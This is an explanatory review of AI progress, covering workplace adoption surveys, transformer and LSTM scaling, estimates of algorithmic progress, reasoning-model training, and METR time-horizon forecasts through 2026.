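More recent figures partly support both sides. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of US workers said in March that they had used AI on the job. In the past week, 24% of these workers had used it every day, 46% on some days and 30% not at all.

The survey also asked people who had used AI in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than one, 31% one or two, 15% three or four, and 15% more than four. Another 10% said AI had saved them no time, and 3% said it had added work. If those in the top group saved six hours and those with added work lost one, the average user saved about two hours. Averaged over all workers, including those who did not use AI, that is about 2% of working time.

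| Measure, US workers | Late 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for work in the past week | 27% | About 39% |
| Used it every day | 10% | About 13% |
| Working time saved, by users' own estimates | 1.4% | About 2% |

The two columns come from different surveys. The Census Bureau counted voice recognition and other machine learning as AI, so the real growth may be smaller than it looks. The polling company Gallup found less regular use in the first quarter of 2026. Half of US employees used AI at work, but only 28% used it daily or weekly, which was still a record, according to Stockton's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

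The consulting firm McKinsey reported in 2025 that more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if most firms have given their employees a new tool without reorganising the work around it. Finishing a report an hour early, for example, adds nothing to profit if approval still takes a week.

National figures don't show a clear effect either. The writer Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan cite in their May 2026 post, points out that US economic growth has been average and unemployment is below 5%. Employment and pay have risen even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. But even if workers had turned all the time they saved into extra output, the increase from 1.4% to 2% would have added only about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. Other causes of year-to-year changes in growth could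 easily hide an effect that small.

So language models have reached workers faster than the personal computer did, which supports the view that they need less adaptation. But profits and economic growth so far are more consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Early use is a poor guide to when larger gains will follow. A quarter of American workers were using personal computers within three years of the IBM PC's launch in 1981, but US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

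## Did transformers and later language-model methods follow the same pattern?

Today's language models use the transformer, which eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced in 2017. Like AlexNet, it displaced an established design within a few years, so it provides a second test of how much a famous new method contributed. This time, researchers have rebuilt the old design and compared it with the new one at a range of sizes.

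### How a transformer differs from an LSTM

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Until 2017 the leading design was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a list of numbers forward as its memory. At each token, it calculates how much of the memory to erase, what to add and which parts to use for the next prediction.

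This design has trouble relating distant words. In "The bridge that the two towns built last year has collapsed", the memory goes through eight more updates after "bridge" before it can help predict "collapsed". Training is also slow, because the network can't process a token until it has finished the previous one. A GPU can work on several texts at once, but it has to process each one token at a time.

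Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced the running memory with attention, which lets a token draw directly on every earlier one. The network turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by each earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for how relevant that token is. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The output is the average of the values, using these weights. For all tokens at once, with d as the length of a key, the calculation is:

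attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the lists. Very large scores would put nearly all the weight on one token and make the network hard to train.

Each layer of the original transformer did this eight times in parallel, with different learned weights. The network also added a pattern of numbers to mark each token's position, because attention by itself ignores word order. During training, a GPU can process all the tokens of a text at the same time. Attention also links "bridge" to "collapsed" in one step.

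The drawback is that the network compares every token with every other token. For n tokens, each represented by d numbers, the work per layer grows with n² × d, compared with n × d² for a recurrent network such as the LSTM. When d is 512, attention needs about a tenth as much work as a recurrent network for a 50-token sentence, but about ten times as much for a 5,000-token document.

As with AlexNet, most of the transformer's parts already existed. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks, and the shortcuts between layers came from the network that won the 2015 ImageNet challenge. The new step was to remove recurrence.

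In translation, the transformer reduced training compute much more than it improved quality. Vaswani and colleagues measured quality by overlap with human translations. From English to German, their smaller network scored 27.3. The best earlier result was 26.4, from a group of convolutional networks that took 23 times as much compute to train. Their larger network scored 28.4. From English to French, the smaller network did worse than its rivals, but the larger one scored 41.8, half a point above the previous record, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Compared with the best single networks, the saving was five- or sixfold.

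### Did the error rate break from its trend in 2017?

People who think AI progress is smooth sometimes point out that a graph of language-model error shows no break in 2017. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Its natural logarithm is the loss that training is meant to reduce.

Baevski and Auli (2018), in *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*, list the best results on WikiText-103, a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles.

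| Best published result | Perplexity | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40.8 | – |
| 2017 | 37.2 | 0.09 |
| 2018 | 33.0 | 0.12 |
| 2018 | 29.2 | 0.12 |
| Transformer, September 2018 | 18.7 | 0.45 |

So there was a break from the trend on this benchmark, but it came in 2018. The transformer reduced the loss by more than the previous three improvements combined. It was one or two years ahead of trend by the method AI Impacts used for AlexNet, an even smaller jump than AlexNet's.

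Better data can't explain the break, because WikiText-103 comes with its own training text. Attention explains only part of the break. With conventional word representations, Baevski and Auli's transformer had a perplexity of 24.9. Giving common words longer lists of numbers than rare ones, and reusing those lists for the output, lowered it to 20.5. Using longer passages of text lowered it to 18.7. If the changes are credited in that order, the basic transformer accounts for just over a third of the fall in loss.

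Older designs did not catch up quickly. In June 2019, *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* reported a perplexity of 28.0 on the same benchmark, which its authors believed was the best for any recurrent or convolutional network of similar size.

On another benchmark, Billion Word, the record hardly changed. A group of more than ten models, mostly LSTMs, had reached a perplexity of 23.7 in 2016, and the largest transformer reached 23.0. The transformer was still a large improvement over the best earlier single network, which had scored 28.0. Billion Word consists of separate sentences, so a network can't use distant context. The claim of a smooth curve is right about 2017 and about the Billion Word record, but wrong about WikiText-103 in 2018.

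### The estimate of a 22,000-fold gain

Benchmark records mix better methods with more compute. To separate the two, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation of this form:

loss = a/N^α + b/D^β

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The fit also multiplies N and D by constant factors for each passing year, so a 2020 model counts as larger and trained on more tokens than a 2015 model with the same N and D.

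On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Erdil and Besiroglu found a similar halving time for vision, nine months.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated from 2014 to 2023 and got a gain of about 22,000-fold, but they call this extrapolation naive. Later papers often quote the figure for 2012 to 2023. Nothing in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The total is also very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of exactly 8.4 months would give a gain of about 7,400-fold, and the two ends of the interval would give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

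The researchers also tested whether the pace of progress had changed by letting the halving time differ before and after a chosen year. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference was small with other cut-off years. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though a smaller one might not have shown up in their data.

Added compute improved language models more than better methods did. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same nine years. Using Shapley values, Ho and colleagues credit methods with 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% of the improvement from an early transformer to GPT-3. The share due to methods had also fallen in vision, though less steeply.

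They estimate that the transformer itself reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of progress. The estimate assumes that a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage whatever its size. If its advantage grows with size, a single number cannot describe the saving.

### What a scaling exponent is

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text.

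No model can predict every word, so some loss always remains. The researchers put this floor at 1.9. Above it, loss falls with training compute C along a power law:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^−α

The scaling exponent α determines how quickly extra compute reduces the loss. It was 0.093 for the transformer, so ten times the compute reduces the loss above the floor by 19% (10^−0.093 ≈ 0.81). The LSTM's exponent was 0.067, which gives a 14% reduction.

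Because of that small difference, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72, to match an LSTM trained with compute C. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's therefore grows as C^0.28 and nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

| Point of comparison | Compute saved by the transformer |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 times |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29 times |
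| Typical compute in 2017, extrapolated | About 77 times |

The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement: its benefit grows with training compute. The many changes to transformers since 2017 were not scale-dependent. A version without four of the main changes had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern design's.

### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They started from a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights and measured how much more compute each altered version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

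| Newer component | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a different function inside each unit | 1.17 times |
| Rotary position markers | 1.44 times |
| Normalising the numbers before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| Normalising without subtracting the average | 1.09 times |
| AdamW instead of the simplest rule for adjusting weights | 1.67 times |
| Different schedules for the size of the adjustments | Less than 1.05 times |

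Multiplying all the individual gains, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but the modern transformer achieved a 7.9-fold saving. The four changes made since the original transformer should together have produced a 3.55-fold saving, but they produced only a 1.33-fold saving. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts do not fit together. Removing one component can therefore make it look more important than it was.

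Gains from other studies bring the total at this small size to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold. The researchers looked for the remaining gains at larger scale, where a second scale-dependent improvement also matters.

The Chinchilla correction is named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more text. An influential rule from 2020 favoured large models. Under that rule, a developer with ten times more compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and increase the text only 1.9 times. DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. GPT-3 had trained on only 1.7 tokens per weight, compared with about 20 under the corrected rule.

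The earlier rule went wrong partly because researchers had fitted it to small models, and it wasted more compute as models grew. Ho and colleagues estimate that correcting it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for PaLM, a much larger model. The correction did not require a new kind of network.

Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold.

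| Source of the gain | Compute saved | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 times | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. Most of the remaining 2.6-fold gain comes from mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, which the researchers credit with a factor of two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) spreads the 2.6-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which comes to about 9% a year, compared with the 170% a year implied by the halving time of 8.4 months.

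The apparently steady stream of discoveries may therefore be mostly one discovery becoming more valuable as budgets grow. Steven Byrnes makes the same point with a thought experiment in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose researchers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them larger. If the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, the usual method would show tenfold algorithmic progress, even though nobody had improved an algorithm.

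The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the model used as the baseline. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, mixture-of-experts transformers become 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but show no yearly progress relative to an ordinary transformer, because their advantage over it stays at a factor of two.

### How much depends on the extrapolation

The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million weights, less than half as many as AlexNet. The LSTM runs used no more than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, requires extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000. Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 estimate, criticises this extrapolation in a 2026 review for the research group Epoch AI, noting that the effect of scale may itself change with scale.

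The total is very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the exponents by 25%, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they let that loss vary, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but the altered curves no longer matched the experiments. The abstract for a 2026 conference gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure.

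The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which gave the transformer little chance to use distant context.

The same two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the exponents, so that finding is more robust than the estimate of the total. The experiments may even understate how much progress depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP.

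Progress might have continued even if budgets had stayed flat. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected compute to grow. With fixed compute, they might have looked for better ways to use small runs, as some university laboratories do now. Whether progress would have continued matters for forecasts in which AI systems improve themselves on a fixed supply of chips, but the history of language models cannot settle the question because compute kept growing.

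### Better data or better methods?

Beren Millidge gives another explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers have moved from training on raw web pages to training on carefully filtered text and examples written by other models, and they spend billions of dollars on data. A model that learns from better text needs less compute to reach the same score, and researchers fitting a statistical model can easily attribute that saving to a better algorithm.

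The fit by Ho and colleagues cannot rule this out. Nearly all of its estimated gain came from getting more out of each token of text, and hardly any from each weight. That could mean better text or better ways of learning from it. The split is very uncertain, since the data are consistent with no gain from either source taken alone.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of training text and model design separately. They took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 relative to the 2019 text, and the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7 relative to the 2019 design.

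Together, the newest design and text gave a saving of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying their separate savings would give 44-fold, so these gains overlapped, much like those in the ablations.

The 2019 design was GPT-2, already a transformer, so these results are consistent with the transformer's large role. They suggest that data mattered more than design after the switch to transformers, at least for small models. Patel and Han warn that strict filtering may help large models less, since large models can also learn from poorer text. They also think newer designs may be valuable mainly because they make huge training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit that tests on small models cannot detect.

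Training on text selected for its educational value should help a model answer knowledge questions more than it helps with predicting the text of Wikipedia articles, the main test used by Ho and colleagues. Better data is therefore a stronger explanation for recent benchmark scores than for the 22,000-fold estimate.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient code and 8 from better data. He chose these guesses to fit the total, and he says he is no expert on training language models. Like Patel and Han, though, he estimates that data contributed more than design.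 He also estimates that learning methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

### Catching up with the leaders

Estimates for recent years are much higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing result falls. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to show how fast that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average across levels was close to 60-fold.

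The individual lines ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and some rested on only two or three models. A commenter on the full post suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the commenter withdrew that objection.

Other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks. Some also reason at length before answering, which moves part of the compute from training to use. And a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

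Catching up can therefore be much faster than progress at the frontier. Scher distinguishes the two and makes no claim about the frontier. For catching up, he forecast 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

In his review for Epoch AI, Ho estimates overall progress at about tenfold a year, including the training that follows the main run, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that his earlier estimate, from 2024, assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

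| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same period, rebuilt from separate changes | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Easy questions, small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 times |
| MIRI | Repeating an earlier result, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 10 times |

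Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Ho doubts that design changes alone could explain his own figure. At tenfold a year, the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would mean a millionfold gain, yet the two networks are fairly similar. He thinks both better data and scale-dependent improvements contributed. Data probably explains more of the most recent gains, because models kept improving during a year when training compute grew little.

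### How this compares with vision

In both fields, one design change mattered far more than most others, and its value depended on having enough compute. Convolutional networks at first led only slightly on small images, but they led by about ten points on ImageNet. This looks like a scale-dependent improvement, but the tasks differed as well as the compute, and these results do not give a scaling exponent for either method.

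Vision and language were less alike in the years after their breakthroughs. In vision, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. In language, the post-2017 design changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested together reduced the compute needed by only 1.33-fold at small scale. The comparison is a little unfair because the vision figure uses the best of many complete networks, while the language figure covers just four changes. Even so, a vision researcher who had kept to two gaming cards would have gained a great deal from the methods that followed AlexNet, while a language researcher on a small, fixed budget would have gained mostly from better training text.

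## Did reasoning models speed up progress?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model trained to work through problems in writing before answering. It was the first widely used reasoning model. Progress in mathematics and programming has been faster since then, but researchers disagree about whether this pace will last.

By 2022, researchers already knew that language models did better on hard questions when asked to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. Those models had mostly learned to write such steps by imitating text, whereas OpenAI trained o1 on whether the steps led to the right answer.

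### How reasoning models learn

To train a reasoning model, a developer starts with an ordinary language model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. The program scores the final answers, and training adjusts the model's weights so that the words in higher-scoring attempts become more likely and the words in lower-scoring ones less likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward instead of by example.

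Suppose a model tries to solve an equation eight times and gets it right twice. With one point for each right answer, the average score is 0.25. A common version of the method subtracts this average from each score, so a right attempt counts +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves on some attempts but not all.

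The model can find its own ways of working, such as checking a result or starting again when an approach fails, without anyone writing out a solution for it to copy. These methods make answers longer, and a model that writes ten times as many words needs at least ten times as much computing for each answer. Several things therefore changed at once in late 2024, so it is hard to tell how much of the later progress came from the training itself.

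### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are too short-lived to show a change in the pace of progress, because models soon get nearly everything right. Researchers get around this in two main ways.

One is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times as a measure of difficulty. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

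chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 67% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

The horizon does not measure how long a model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

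The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, chosen so that σ(α × (C − D)) is as close as possible to the actual scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that have no benchmarks in common can be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

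The two measures mostly agree. Ho and Denain's group found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. But a single score doesn't show that a model is better at some skills than others. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on a mathematics version of the index. On a software version it scores 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

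### Epoch AI's test for a faster pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a combined score on several mathematics benchmarks, and a score on WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | What it would mean |
|---|---|
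| One straight line | The same gain every year |
| Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | A change of pace at a date chosen by the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | The yearly gain grows by a fixed amount |
| Power law | The total gain grows as a power of time |
| Exponential | The yearly gain grows by a fixed percentage |
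| Hyperbola | The measure becomes infinite at a finite date |

A curve with more parameters can nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the test.

Two separate trend lines gave the best predictions for the index, the time horizons and the mathematics score. Reasoning models made a one-off jump above the older line and then improved two to three times as fast. AlexNet also brought both a jump and a change of pace. On METR's time-horizon measure, a straight line already means exponential growth, so the faster improvement meant that the horizon doubled in less time.

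Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the evidence for a faster pace is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape. The test was also not completely blind, because Epoch AI separated reasoning models from the rest after seeing how well they did. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to separate them.

WeirdML results showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Recent training has not focused on these conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

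The scale matters here too, as it did for ImageNet. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI models than tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, which had a 4-minute horizon, and GPT-5. Reasoning models arrived in the same period, so part of their jump in time horizon may be due to METR's choice of tasks. The other two measures that accelerated do not depend on how long tasks take people.

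In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the broader objection that capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. A researcher needs such a scale to say that AI is speeding up or slowing down. The objection is a good reason not to read much into the exact shape of a curve, but it matters less for practical claims, such as that a model can now do a task that takes a person a day.

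### Why gains are largest where a program can check the answer

All three measures that accelerated consist mainly of mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of a huge number of attempts. A program needs very little compute to compare a number with the right answer or run a piece of code. It can also check a formal proof, which helped AI systems solve open mathematical problems in 2026.

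No program can check whether a research direction is promising. Experts take time to judge one and may disagree, and it may take years to find out whether they were right. A developer can use another language model as the judge, but training then rewards whatever that model rates highly, even when its ratings are wrong.

METR added tasks of this kind in November 2026. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. On the design task, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

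Results on ordinary office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index.

Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. Models completed tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time at OpenAI, and tasks of about 9 minutes at the same rate at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

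An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons other than their length. If a fifth of the requests at a company are impossible because of missing information or a broken system, even a perfect model cannot complete more than 80% of them. So the true gap in ability may be much smaller than 33-fold. But a company that wants to hand over work has to deal with those failures too.

### The case that progress is about to level off

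Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, read METR's data differently. They argue that a technology follows an S-curve, improving quickly when it is new and then levelling off. Larger models and more data drove progress first, and training for reasoning took over as those gains faded. In their view, overall progress looked exponential only because the second curve began to rise as the first was flattening, and the second will flatten too without another breakthrough.

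Their theorem describes what happens when several S-curves multiply. It takes k curves with turning points spaced α apart, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Each curve is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point. Well before the first turning point, the product grows exponentially. Its growth slows between the turning points. After the last turning point, the product is at least a quarter of its final value, so it can at most quadruple.

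With two curves and α = 4, the turning points are at times 4 and 8.

| Time | First curve | Second curve | Product | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.000006 | – |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | 49 times |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 31 times |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 12 times |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 4.7 times |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.8 times |
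| 12 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.1 times |

Between times 4 and 8, the first curve only doubles, but the product grows 55-fold because the second curve rises steeply. Someone who saw only the product up to time 8 could easily expect large gains to continue, but the product can at most double after that.

In this simple version the growth rate falls from the start, so it cannot reproduce the speed-up that Epoch AI found. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data can:

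horizon = base ability × (1 + γ × reasoning ability)

Because of the 1, reasoning adds almost nothing at first and can then lift growth again. If the second curve in the example turned at time 12 and γ were 50, growth over two units of time would rise from 1.9-fold just before time 8 to 3.7-fold just after it. Progress can therefore accelerate and still level off later. Epoch AI's study cannot rule out a later levelling off, since none of its eight curves has a ceiling.

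Ge and colleagues fitted their curves to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. A single S-curve had its turning point on 6 June 2025. The two-part version puts the turning point for base ability in November 2024 and forecasts one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. That forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

The single S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This is weaker evidence for the S-curve than it seems, because the errors are measured in units of time. A small percentage error on GPT-5 counts for more than any error on GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, so the last few models largely determine where the curve bends. METR instead fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives every doubling equal weight.

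Another of their results shows how much the fitting rule matters. A two-part model built from exponentials had an error of 2,875, even though it is identical to METR's simple exponential when reasoning contributes nothing. If both had been fitted by the same rule, the two-part model could not have done worse than the simple curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are unfair and offer their model as a plausible alternative, not a refutation.

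METR had already considered an S-curve and rejected it because METR saw no sign of a slowdown. Without a slowdown, tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the curve's ceiling.

### Testing the forecast against the results of 2026

The single S-curve failed almost immediately. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed turning point, when the curve would have been more than halfway to its ceiling, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes must level off below about four and a half hours.

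The paper is dated 9 February 2026. Eleven days later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results, with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had enlarged its task set in the meantime, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but even the low end of the interval is above the ceiling.

The two-part forecast needs later data. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, the rate in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it would have reached about 7 hours by July 2026. The total can at most quadruple after the last turning point, so the ceiling would be no higher than about 28 hours, or nearer 14 if base ability had almost levelled off, as Ge and colleagues believe.

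| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026 and put only a 20% chance on it exceeding about 40 hours.

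GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is well above even the 28-hour ceiling, but horizons this long are uncertain. Human times for METR's new tasks are mostly estimates. In the January 2026 version, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler, calculates that a consistent error in human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would put GPT-6 Astra's horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, and the low end is below the ceiling.

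Doubling times are more reliable, since they changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. An S-curve cannot keep doubling every 3.6 months past its last turning point. But a slowdown that began in July would barely change a trend fitted to several years of models.

Epoch's index has also kept rising at about the new pace. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, 16 points above GPT-5, and by mid-November two newer models were at the top. The earlier rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 was 20 points in roughly a year. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November, however, so small differences are hard to interpret.

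There is also evidence that base ability kept improving. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without letting it write out any reasoning and found a time horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because GPT-6 Astra solved almost all their tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with base ability levelling off in 2024.

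The recent pace may also be due to AI helping to develop AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic. The study found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3). It also found that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

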